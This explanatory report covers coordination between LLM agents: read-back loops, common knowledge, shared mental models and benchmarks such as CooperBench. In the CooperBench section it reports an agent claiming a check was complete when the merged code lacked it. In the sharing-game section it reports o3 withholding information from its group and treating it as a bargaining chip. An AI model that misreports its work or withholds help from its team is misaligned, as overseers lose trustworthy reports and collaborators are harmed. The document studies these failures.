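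A failure counted as silent if the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. Of the 8,335 failures with complete enough records to tell, 20.7% were silent. The share depended heavily on the fault. No failure was silent when the software withheld the evidence one agent was handing to another, or delayed it past its deadline, because the missing message was itself a symptom. When the software removed part of the content but left a valid message, 76.2% of failures were silent. In one case, a verifying agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, although its rules called for rejection. The agents still produced the right answer, but they failed the task because the answer had to be supported by evidence they no longer had.

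An "OK" after each message would have helped little, since the partial messages did arrive. A read-back might have helped if the sender noticed what was missing from it, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that. They introduced the faults deliberately in one software framework, so their percentages do not show how often such faults arise in ordinary use.

### How much error a loop can remove

A simple model shows how much depends on the sender's check. Let *m* be the probability that the receiver misreads an instruction, and *d* the probability that the sender notices a wrong read-back. Assume that the sender never rejects a correct one. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

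- The receiver understands, and the sender accepts: 1 − *m*
- The receiver misreads, and the sender misses it: *m*(1 − *d*)
- The receiver misreads, and the sender notices: *md*

Only a noticed mistake leads to another attempt, which starts from the same position. If the pair repeats the loop until the sender accepts, the probability *e* that an error remains satisfies *e* = *m*(1 − *d*) + *md* × *e*. Solving for *e* gives

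*e* = *m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*).

With a misreading rate of 5%, a chain of ten handoffs gives these results:

| Sender's detection rate | Error left in each handoff | Chains of ten with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 5.0% | 40% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 34% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 10% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the 5% is not a measurement. In this example, a loop with a careless check uses nearly as many messages as a loop with a careful one but removes little error. Repetition adds few messages, since the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − *md*), or 1.04 at a detection rate of 80%. Most of the added messages are the two extra ones that every instruction needs, even when the receiver understood it at once.

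The model also assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads an ambiguous sentence may well misread it again when the sender repeats it. If half of the second and later readings are wrong, a detection rate of 80% leaves errors in 1.7% of handoffs instead of 1.0%, and about 15% of the chains contain an error. A sender that notices a mistake should therefore reword the instruction rather than repeat it.

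Misreadings are harder to catch between copies of the same model, because both copies may make the same one. Suppose the engineer writes that the database is "good to restart after last night's backup", meaning after someone has checked the backup. The diagnosis agent takes this as permission to restart and passes it on. The repair agent, running on the same model, reads it the same way, so its read-back matches what the diagnosis agent believes and the mistake goes unnoticed. If a sender shares three quarters of the receiver's misreadings and catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 20% overall, and a third of the chains contain an error again. The actual proportion of shared misreadings would have to be measured for each model and kind of task. Sending the read-back to the engineer avoids this particular problem, since she knows what she meant.

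### What studies of people have measured

The effect of read-backs in aviation is hard to isolate because they are standard practice, so there is no comparable group of airline pilots who acknowledge instructions without repeating them. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, studied recordings from American control centres and found communication errors in fewer than 1% of the controllers' messages. That rate is low, but the system included read-backs, so we can't tell from it what the rate would be without them.

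Some errors persist even when pilots read instructions back. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* (Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) lists three that recur in analyses of flight safety, but gives no rates. The pilot reads the instruction back incorrectly and the controller does not correct it, the pilot reads it back correctly but then does something else, or the pilot reads it back correctly but the controller records it incorrectly. A better check of the read-back, represented in the model by a higher *d*, would catch the first error. It would not prevent the second, which happens after the read-back is complete, so someone also has to check the result.

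The best-known hospital evidence comes from I-PASS, a programme for handing over patients between shifts. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The synthesis is a read-back in which the incoming doctor restates the main points. Starmer, Spector and colleagues compared 10,740 patient admissions at nine hospitals before and after the programme began (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

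These are large improvements, but the read-back was only one part of the programme. The doctors also received workshops, simulation exercises and feedback from observers, used a standard written format, and worked in hospitals that were campaigning for better handovers. The study had no separate control hospitals, so other changes over the same period could also have contributed. A 2023 study by the same group, covering 32 hospitals, found a 47% fall in harmful events related to handovers, but it relied on doctors' own reports and again introduced the whole programme. It strengthens the case for I-PASS but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the read-back.

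*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly judged such programmes by the errors that follow, because they lack a reliable measure of the handover itself. To measure the effect of read-backs alone, a hospital would have to give two groups the same training and written format, and ask only one group for read-backs. It could then count both the misunderstandings that the sender caught and those that reached the patient.

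In surgery, Prabhakar and colleagues sent a questionnaire on attitudes to read-backs to 180 staff at a Denver hospital, and 92 replied. About 84% agreed that read-backs would significantly reduce verbal errors and improve safety, while 62% considered lack of time a significant barrier. Junior doctors were less convinced than nurses and senior staff. At the time, the hospital required read-backs only for critical test results. The responses suggest that staff would accept wider use, but the study did not measure how many errors read-backs catch.

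Trauma teams rarely complete a loop, even after training in it. Fornander and colleagues transcribed about 4,200 utterances from four real and four simulated emergencies at a Swedish hospital. They counted a reply as a read-back only if the receiver repeated some of the information, so "yes" did not qualify. Only 3.6% of utterances in the real cases were part of a closed loop, compared with 7.7% in the simulations. These figures overstate how often loops were completed, because two steps were enough to count. Confirmations were the most common kind of utterance in the real cases, at 17%, but most were a plain "yes" or "OK".

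The gap was wider for talk about tasks, at 2.0% in real cases and 9.6% in simulations. Fornander and colleagues suggest that people may use the approved form more when they know somebody is assessing them, although the simulated patients were also sicker and needed more urgent action. The study gives a reliable picture of how eight teams talked, but it left out instructions that nobody answered and did not relate the loops to patients' outcomes, so it does not show the effect of leaving a loop unclosed.

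Other emergency workers report a similar pattern. Zimmer, Czarniecki and Sahm (2021), in *Communication of preclinical emergency teams in critical situations*, surveyed 714 members of German ambulance services. Of these, 43% said they always or often repeat instructions, and 57% said they rarely or never do. About 74% said they always or often report when they have completed a task. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and the Swedish recordings suggest that such descriptions may make behaviour look better than it is.

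There is a reasonable argument for leaving some loops open. Fornander and colleagues note that rigid repetition adds to the talk in a busy room, and that team members around the same patient can often see whether a colleague has understood. They also cite studies in which staff read back medication orders more often than other instructions, which seems a sensible use of limited attention. Jacobsson and colleagues cite research on obstetric emergencies in which teams that closed their loops managed critical tasks more efficiently, but this may be because better teams communicate more carefully in general.

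The diagnosis agent cannot see the repair agent's tool calls unless the software displays them, so it has less indirect evidence that an instruction was understood than a nurse who can watch a colleague work. This is a reason to use read-backs more often between agents than between people, at least for actions that are hard to undo.

### Do read-backs work between language models?

The human figures cannot be applied directly to agents, because their errors tend to have different causes. A pilot may mishear a number over a noisy radio, while an agent receives it as text and is more likely to misinterpret it. A controller may stop listening to read-backs when tired, which an agent won't do, but an agent may accept almost any read-back that sounds plausible.

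Direct tests of read-back are hard to find. A good one would give agents the same instructions with and without a read-back, and measure how often the receiver went wrong and how often the sender noticed. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) cites a survey of 448 papers that found few ways of evaluating how language models build shared understanding through dialogue. Zhou and colleagues test a mechanism they call "readback", but it fetches the evidence again from its source rather than having one agent restate an instruction for another to check.

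The closest substitutes are checks in which a program translates a statement into formal code, translates the code back into English, and compares the two English versions. This resembles a read-back, because a mistake in the first translation should show up in the second. *claimcheck* (2026) reports on several such checks. One accepted all 60 correct originals and rejected between 40% and 70% of each kind of incorrect version. In another study, a language model found mistakes better by comparing the English directly with the code than by translating the code back first. The direct comparison scored 0.85 and the back-translation 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms.

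If senders caught between 40% and 70% of wrong read-backs, roughly 15% to 27% of the ten-step chains in the model above would still contain an error. That range is not a reliable forecast, because mathematical statements and formal code differ greatly from instructions about a database. But the result supports checking the intended tool call directly where possible, rather than relying on a paraphrase.

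A paraphrase can also hide a mistake. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reviews work on machine translation in which a bad translation looked perfect when translated back into the original language, because the system translating it back had recovered the intended meaning. Similarly, the repair agent could draw on the original instruction to write a fluent read-back while its plan included a restart. In one study that *INVAR-Agri* cites, translating back raised 52 users' confidence without improving their translations. In another, with physicians, it caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. A read-back can therefore help, but one that matches the instruction is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

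The sender's willingness to disagree also matters. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found that agents sometimes abandoned their assigned roles and mirrored their partner. The rate reached 70% for some combinations of model and task, and was 32.8% even for advanced reasoning models. A sender that mirrors the receiver would be a poor judge of the read-back. But the problem appeared as conversations grew to seven or more turns, and a single confirmation loop takes only three messages. Requiring structured responses at selected points reduced the rate to 9%. These findings give some reason to use fixed fields in read-backs and keep the exchange short, although the experiment did not involve read-backs.

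### Why acknowledgements never add up to certainty

Two agents that understand each other perfectly can still have trouble coordinating if their messages can get lost. In the classic example, two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy between them. They will win if they attack together, but an army that attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

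The first general sends "attack at dawn". He can't be sure the message will arrive, so he asks for an acknowledgement. The second general receives the message and sends one back, but now she can't tell whether it arrived. If it didn't, the first general will stay in camp and she will attack alone. If he acknowledges her acknowledgement, he can't tell whether that arrived either, and the same is true for whoever sends the latest message, however many they exchange.

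More messages do not solve the problem. Suppose some plan for exchanging messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the plan that needs the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so will attack either way. Since the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the receiver must also attack even if the message is lost. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest. A joint attack can be guaranteed only by a plan that needs no messages at all, such as an agreement the generals made before they separated.

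Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe this in terms of what each general knows. Let *p* be the fact that the first general has proposed an attack at dawn. When his message arrives, the second general knows *p*. When her acknowledgement arrives, the first general knows that she knows *p*. When his reply arrives, she knows that he knows that she knows *p*. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows.

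Common knowledge requires every level. Write *Ep* for "everyone knows *p*" and *EEp* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *p*". Common knowledge of *p* then means

*Cp* = *Ep* and *EEp* and *EEEp*, and so on without end.

A finite exchange of messages can establish only finitely many levels of "A knows that B knows". Halpern and Moses proved that when delivery is not guaranteed, communication cannot create common knowledge that the parties would not have had without it. They also showed that a perfectly coordinated attack requires common knowledge. A better language model would not help, because the obstacle is the unreliable channel.

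Agents can face this problem whenever two actions are safe only if both happen. Suppose the shop wants to move its payments to a second processor at 15:00. The repair agent has to redirect the payments, and the processor's agent has to open its system to them. If only the repair agent acts, customers' payments fail. No series of confirmations can guarantee that the agents will either both act at 15:00 or both hold off.

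### Acting without certainty

Designers can often avoid the need for simultaneous action. The processor's agent could open its system first and report that it's ready, and the repair agent could redirect the payments only after receiving the report. If the report never arrives, the open system sits idle for a while, which does no harm. So the repair agent needs to know that the processor is ready, but the processor doesn't need to know that the repair agent knows.

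Message identifiers make it safe to repeat an instruction. The diagnosis agent gives its instruction a unique identifier and includes the same identifier each time it resends the instruction. The receiving software keeps a list of the identifiers it has already handled. If one arrives again, the software returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. The wording of the instruction can also offer some protection. "Set the limit to 200" has the same effect however often the repair agent carries it out, but "raise the limit by 100" increases the limit each time.

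The sender also needs a timeout, the time it waits before resending the message or giving up. The sender can't tell from a timeout alone what went wrong. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, timeouts resulted from lost data, irregular delays, broken connections and several other faults, and even a fixed delay produced a late message in some runs and a timeout in others. When the diagnosis agent hears nothing, the repair agent may have missed the instruction, or it may have changed the limit but its reply was lost. Resending is safe in both cases if the second copy has the same identifier.

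Zhou and colleagues tested these measures against damaged messages in 1,098 runs. Resending messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when the researchers withheld or duplicated messages, but had little effect when they altered the evidence inside them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again raised success from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete messages, and from 50.0% to 100% for messages whose evidence referred to the wrong thing. Of the 106 failures without protection, resending and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9% and the evidence check fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap, so a team needs both kinds of protection.

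The evidence check worked only if the team could still reach an uncorrupted copy of the evidence. In a follow-up test, agents connected in a single line recovered in all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first handoff. They recovered in none when it also affected the repair messages, because the resent evidence was corrupted too. These tests were small and covered a narrow range of faults, so the perfect scores may not carry over to other systems.

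The full check isn't needed every time. In runs without faults, fetching the evidence again only after a failed check used two fewer network requests per run (13% to 15%) than fetching it every time, and was equally successful. A similar policy would suit confirmation loops. The repair agent could send a simple acknowledgement for routine information and a full read-back for anything involving a blocker, a production system or a customer's money. Confirmation loops can also take too long in an emergency, which is another reason to reserve them for important instructions.

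### How agents confirm each other forever

Two agents may keep replying to each other after people would usually have stopped, especially when the software starts a model each time a message arrives and sends whatever the model writes. For example, the repair agent reports that it has set the limit, and the diagnosis agent thanks it and confirms. That message starts the repair agent again, which confirms the confirmation and offers further help, and the diagnosis agent replies again. Each reply is reasonable as a response to the message before it, but together they take time and money without changing anything.

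The endless back-and-forth handoffs that Chopra and colleagues describe are more harmful because the work never gets done. Both patterns occur because the agents have no rule for which message ends the exchange. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with access to email, chat and files were susceptible to conversational loops that used up resources. It also cites earlier research that found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks.

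*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) argues that loops are a normal part of how agents work, not a fault in themselves. A loop becomes endless when no effective limit covers the whole path by which it repeats. Common limits include a maximum number of turns, a timeout, a cap on retries and a budget. If the repair agent may take at most ten turns each time it starts, and every incoming message restarts it, two agents can exchange thousands of messages without either reaching its limit. Turns therefore have to be counted across the whole exchange, so each message needs a conversation identifier as well as its own.

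A limit on the length of an exchange stops the waste but does not settle the matter under discussion. To settle it, one agent needs the authority to end the exchange. In a medical example from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two models separately assess whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis, then exchange their verdicts and reasons. After each round, one of them decides and announces whether the exchange will continue, up to a maximum number of rounds. That model has authority only over when the conversation ends, not over the whole task. The dialogue in *GenCoord* instead has a hard limit of eight calls to the models.

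For an ordinary instruction, the simplest rule is that nobody replies to a confirmation. The diagnosis agent sends the instruction, the repair agent reads it back, and the diagnosis agent confirms. The repair agent then acts. If the confirmation does not arrive in time, the repair agent resends the read-back with the same identifier, and the diagnosis agent repeats its confirmation. After, say, three attempts without a confirmation, the repair agent stops, leaves the setting as it was and alerts the engineer. If the repair agent makes the change, it sends one report with the new value, and the diagnosis agent checks the database without replying.

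## Building and maintaining a shared mental model

A confirmation loop confirms one instruction at a time. Between instructions, each agent acts on its own beliefs about the task and the others' work. In the payment incident, the customer agent writes its next notice based on what it thinks the repair agent is doing. A team has a shared mental model when its members' beliefs are compatible enough for their actions to fit together.

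### What the members have to believe

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared Mental Models in Expert Team Decision Making*, used the idea to explain how experienced crews coordinate when they have little time to talk. Each member predicts what the others will do and need, and acts on the prediction. They distinguish beliefs about four things:

| Beliefs about | In the payment incident |
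|---|---|
| The task | Payments are timing out, and a restart has to wait for a confirmed backup |
| The equipment | A restart interrupts every payment in progress |
| The teammates | The repair agent can change settings but cannot see customers' messages |
| The interaction | The repair agent reports each change before the customer agent writes to anyone |

The agents do not need identical beliefs. The customer agent does not need to know how to raise a connection limit, but it must expect that the repair agent will wait for the engineer.

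Copies of one language model start with almost the same general knowledge, so they are likely to agree about what a database is and what a restart does. They share no knowledge of the current job until they read the same records or exchange messages. This can be hard to notice, because their shared training leads them to write in the same style and use the same terms even when they mean different files.

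### Similar beliefs and accurate beliefs

A team can agree on something false. If the repair agent and the customer agent both wrongly believe that the engineer has confirmed the backup, their actions will be consistent, but the repair agent will restart an unprotected database. Researchers therefore measure how similar team members' mental models are separately from how accurate those models are.

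Researchers often measure mental models in human teams by asking each member to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, such as "altitude" and "speed" for a flight crew. Software turns the ratings into a network of linked concepts. The overlap between two members' networks shows how similar their mental models are, and the overlap with an expert's network shows how accurate each model is. Other researchers use questionnaires or ask members to draw the network themselves.

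Suppose two agents each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the payment incident. They agree on nine, getting six right and three wrong, and disagree on the tenth, which only one gets right. Their similarity is 90%, but their accuracy is only 70% and 60%. Comparing their answers would reveal the disagreement on the tenth question but not the three mistakes they share.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of human teams. Teams with better-developed shared knowledge worked together and performed better, and the link with performance remained after the researchers controlled for the teams' behaviour and motivation. Their second meta-analysis, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), found that shared models predicted performance however researchers measured them, but predicted how well members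 worked together only when the measure captured how concepts were connected. The accuracy of members' models may matter more than their similarity. *Relationships Among Team Ability Composition, Team Mental Models, and Team Performance* (Edwards, Day and colleagues, 2006) found that accuracy was the stronger predictor of performance in two-person teams learning a complex computer task. Most of this evidence is correlational, and some of the effect may run the other way, since a team that works well together has more chances to learn how its members think.

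Agents are easier to question than people because researchers can copy each agent's context at any moment and put the same questions to every copy without disturbing the originals. However, the answers may not match what determines an agent's next action. Researchers can also record what each agent has had the chance to learn. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) represents 1,902 programming runs as networks in which messages, file writes and file reads are timestamped links between agents and files. Such a network would show that the repair agent never opened the entry about the backup, but not what an agent that did open it concluded.

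### Common ground and shared plans

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people establish common ground, the information they believe they both accept. People try to do this with the least joint effort, and how much effort it takes depends on the medium. Two engineers at one screen can point at a line of code and see each other hesitate. People exchanging letters can do neither, but they can revise a sentence before sending it and reread the reply. Agents that communicate in text are closer to the letter writers, so they have to put into words much that the engineers would see.

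Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, specify what partners must believe about each other's intentions. A group has a full shared plan for an action when four conditions hold:

- The members mutually believe that they all intend the group to carry out the action.
- They mutually believe in the same set of steps for doing it.
- For each step, some member or subgroup intends to do it and has a plan for doing so.
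- The others believe that this member or subgroup can do the step, and they intend that it should succeed.

The last condition separates a shared plan from a set of individual plans that happen to match. An agent intends *to* do its own step and intends *that* its partner's step succeeds. The second kind of intention obliges it to avoid actions that would hinder its partner, and sometimes to help. If the customer agent learns that the bank will cut off test payments at 15:00, it should tell the repair agent, even though testing is not its job and even if it doesn't know how the repair agent runs its tests.

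In most real plans, the members have not yet chosen every step or decided who will do each one. Grosz and Kraus allow for such partial plans, provided the members also intend to complete the plan together. Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, so agents on an unreliable channel can only approximate it. The theory is still useful for examining a failed collaboration, because it gives four conditions to check, any of which may have been missing.

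### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether two agents could build compatible pieces of software as equals. Each of its 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages, gives two agents the same code and asks each to add a different feature. The features are small, at 52 changed lines on average, and the researchers verified that a single program could contain both. But the features usually affect the same parts of the code, and the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks.

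Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. After at most 100 actions per agent, software merges the two sets of changes. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent receives both descriptions and does all the work.

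Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The detailed counts put the pairs slightly above half. GPT-5 completed 183 tasks as a pair and 315 alone, and Claude completed 168 as a pair and 307 alone. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that very easy tasks may leave agents with effort to spare for coordination. On very hard tasks, a single agent fails too.

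A smaller test used 46 tasks and larger teams. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would occur even without coordination problems, because each added agent can make a mistake. If each agent had the same independent chance of doing its part correctly, the two-agent result would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination problems also reduced success. These tasks came from only three groups and were much easier than the rest, so the rates do not describe large teams in general.

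### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without messaging. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5's success rate was 20.4% with messages and 13.9% without. When an ordinary merge failed, the researchers tried two repairs, first keeping both agents' lines and then calling a small model trained to resolve simple conflicts. After these repairs, GPT-5 succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. Across the five models, the average was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without. Much of the benefit of messaging therefore came from preventing conflicts that software could repair anyway.

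Most of the remaining failures were about what the code should do, which a merge tool cannot settle. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code would pass to each other. The changes merged without a conflict, but the program failed. In Grosz and Kraus's terms, the agents had divided the steps but did not believe in the same plan.

The prompt may have encouraged this. It required agents to prevent any merge conflicts and to share exact line ranges, but included much less about agreeing on how the finished program should behave. Khatua and colleagues had refined the prompt to correct failures they saw with earlier versions, and report that such changes brought only small gains. They did not test a prompt that gave interfaces and expected results as much prominence as line numbers.

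To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent announced where it would add a list of filters, and the other went ahead as if that code would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised a check at certain lines and reported it complete, but the merged code did not contain it |
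| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer |

The largest group is the most relevant to shared mental models because the receiving agent had the information but did not act on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) gives an example. One agent warned its partner that adding both a section header and the first agent's code would cause a conflict. The partner answered that it would add the complete section, including that code. The reply ignored the warning but restated the plan in detail, so an observer checking only for a fluent, relevant answer would have counted the exchange as a success.

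The shares are rough because they correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, and the researchers had to judge which of several problems was the underlying cause. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training plays a part, because developers teach models to distrust claims they cannot check, while an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on a partner's description of code it cannot see. Their experiment did not test this hypothesis.

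### Results with newer models

Newer models have raised the scores, but how far pairs trail a single agent depends on what they can share.

| Date of report | Model | What the pair shared | Pair | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | GPT-5 | Messages | 183 of 652 (28%) | 315 of 652 (48%) |
| January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Messages | 168 of 652 (26%) | 307 of 652 (47%) |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Messages | 13 of 48 (27%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
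| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Messages and code | 329 of 645 (51%) | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The benchmark's standard peer setup | 13 of 47 (28%) | 26 of 47 (55%) |

The figures for GPT-5.5 come from the benchmark's own project. A report by CooperBench (2026), dated 23 May, gave results for the full set of tasks, where the two agents could exchange code through Git, the standard tool for combining programmers' changes. A second report by CooperBench (2026), dated 26 May, compared arrangements on about 50 tasks. Pairs passed 27% of these tasks with messages alone and 56% with shared code, slightly more than a single agent passed. The result with shared code depended on the software around the model. In a different agent program, pairs with shared code passed only 42%, compared with 56% for one agent. The project estimates the noise in such small runs at about 7 percentage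 points either way.

Shared code created a new kind of failure, in which both agents agreed completely about the state of the code but were wrong. In the full set, 32% of the pairs ended with identical versions of the program. Each agent had copied the other's changes until both had the same solution to one feature and the other feature had disappeared.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked the tests against the task descriptions and judged 183 of the 652 tasks unfair. In one group of tasks, for example, a setting is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the tests. Du and colleagues had a stake in the outcome, since their own system had failed 123 of the tasks they excluded. Without the excluded tasks, GPT-5.5 still scores higher alone (66.3%, up from 55.5%) than as a pair with shared code (59.1%, up from 50.5%).

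The Relic system also shows that two agents need not do worse than one. It gives the agents shared work records, makes them review each other's changes, and has both approve the same merged program before submitting it. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, two agents in Relic passed 28, compared with 13 for an ordinary pair and 26 for one agent. The gain over an ordinary pair is large, but the two-task gain over one agent could easily be chance. The comparison also does not show which part of Relic produced the improvement.

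### Understanding a partner and helping it

Programming tasks test coordination and coding skill together. To separate the two, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 models, the newest of them GPT-5, work on a simpler problem, six-by-six mazes. Each agent saw a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could talk in any form for up to 50 turns.

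The score measures progress towards the goal as (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and *b* is the distance left from the last valid position. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and one that ends no closer than it started scores 0. To measure a model's skill alone, Davidson and colleagues gave a single agent both incomplete copies. Almost all the models did significantly worse when paired with another instance of themselves. Since the single agent had the same scattered information, the drop came from having to share it with a partner.

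One pair failed because the first agent gave positions as row and column without explaining this, and the second read them as column and row. The agents first compared the start and the goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same in both notations, so the comparison didn't reveal the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall, the first placed it on the wrong square. The first agent had also said a square was clear, although that square was hidden on its own map. The second agent trusted that report, and the two agreed on a move into a wall.

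OpenAI's o3 avoided such mistakes by opening with its coordinate system, a full list of the squares it could see, and a request for the missing ones. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. A pair with one of each scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When its partner opened vaguely, o3 tended to copy that style and plan one step at a time.

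Newer models still have trouble with simple joint tasks. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports high failure rates for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast in several small environments. In one environment, two agents stood at a fragile bridge, each waiting for the other to cross.

A partner can also understand and still not help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of a model hold different pieces of information, and each needs pieces held by others to complete its tasks. A public directory shows who holds what. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy and neither gains nor loses anything. Every agent has instructions to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asks for what it needs, always answers requests and submits finished tasks at once completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

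The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the agents only had to answer, so a low score suggested they were withholding information. When software answered every request, the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work, so a low score suggested they could not play the game well. The scores below are percentages of what the simple program achieved.

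| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but played badly, while o3 played almost perfectly when it did not need answers from other copies of itself. o3's private notes also suggest that it was reluctant to share. Of these notes, 39.3% contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

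The method separates the two problems less clearly for o3-mini, which answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game but scored two thirds lower when software sent the requests. If automation had only removed a source of mistakes, the score should have risen or stayed the same. The steady stream of requests may have changed how the model behaved, so its low score is weaker evidence that it was unwilling to share.

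The two experiments show why a single measure of teamwork is misleading. In the mazes, o3 was among the best partners, because it could not reach the goal without making itself understood. In the sharing game, where the benefit went to another agent, it was among the worst. It could establish common ground, but it did not reliably help its partner succeed. Both studies used models from 2025, and later models may score differently.

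### Which methods keep beliefs aligned?

Researchers have proposed several ways to help agents understand one another better. Experiments have directly compared some of these methods, but the only evidence for others is that successful agents tend to use them.

In CooperBench, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of the runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 51.5% of the others. Agents in runs without conflicts also referred to specific lines and files more often and asked fewer questions per plan. These are correlations, and they concern conflicts, not success. But CooperBench's later *team harness ablation report*, which covers teams with a lead agent, found conflicts in 81% of the runs where agents claimed parts of the work early and in 71% of the others. The rate was also higher when agents agreed on an interface (the way two pieces of code call each other), at 83% compared with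 78%. Agents may discuss ownership and interfaces more when they notice that their work overlaps, and the overlap would then explain both the discussion and the conflicts.

The maze experiments provide causal evidence that the opening of a conversation matters. Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the first message, then replaced it with a weaker model for the rest of the conversation. This substantially improved the scores of weak pairs, even though o3 had seen only half the maze and so could not have given away the whole route. When o3 joined later instead, it helped less the longer the weak agents had been talking. The experiment shows that a good opening from a strong model helps, but not that telling a weak model to start with a plan would have the same effect.

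Designers can also give agents a plan for interacting. Yadav and colleagues added three rules to the instructions: ask for everything you need, send what others ask for, and submit a task as soon as you can. GPT-5-mini then completed about 157 tasks instead of 79, and o3's output rose by 83%. A bonus for each piece of information shared helped o3 more, nearly tripling its output. A clear procedure may therefore be enough for an agent that does not know how to cooperate, but an agent that withholds information may need a reason to share it.

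**A record of what the partner knows.** An agent can keep a list of what it has told each partner, what the partner has acknowledged, and which version of a file the partner last read. The repair agent's list might show that the customer agent knows about the higher connection limit but has not acknowledged the wait for the backup, so the repair agent would know which message to send next. The expectation failures in CooperBench suggest that an agent should also list the changes each partner has announced and how they affect its own work.

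None of these experiments tested such lists directly. The nearest causal evidence is about shared notes in CooperBench teams with a lead, where removing the shared notepad cut successes from 31 to 15 out of 50, and removing the task list cut them to 20. However, the notes contained information about the work, not about what agents' partners believed.

A shared record also helps only if agents write to it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had a shared store but were not told to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials and a Google Pro-tier model in none. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote to the store, and also in whether they checked it again after their partner had written. Designers should therefore require agents to do both.

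An agent can give its partner evidence to check by pasting the exact definition of a function into its message, instead of writing that the function is ready. Khatua and colleagues recommend this because successful pairs of agents made specific commitments that a partner could verify. They did not compare pairs that pasted definitions with pairs that did not.

The evidence for sharing the work itself is better. On the same small set of tasks, GPT-5.5 pairs with access to each other's code succeeded about twice as often as pairs that could only exchange messages. But the identical programs show that access is not enough. The agents also have to test for both features after combining their changes.

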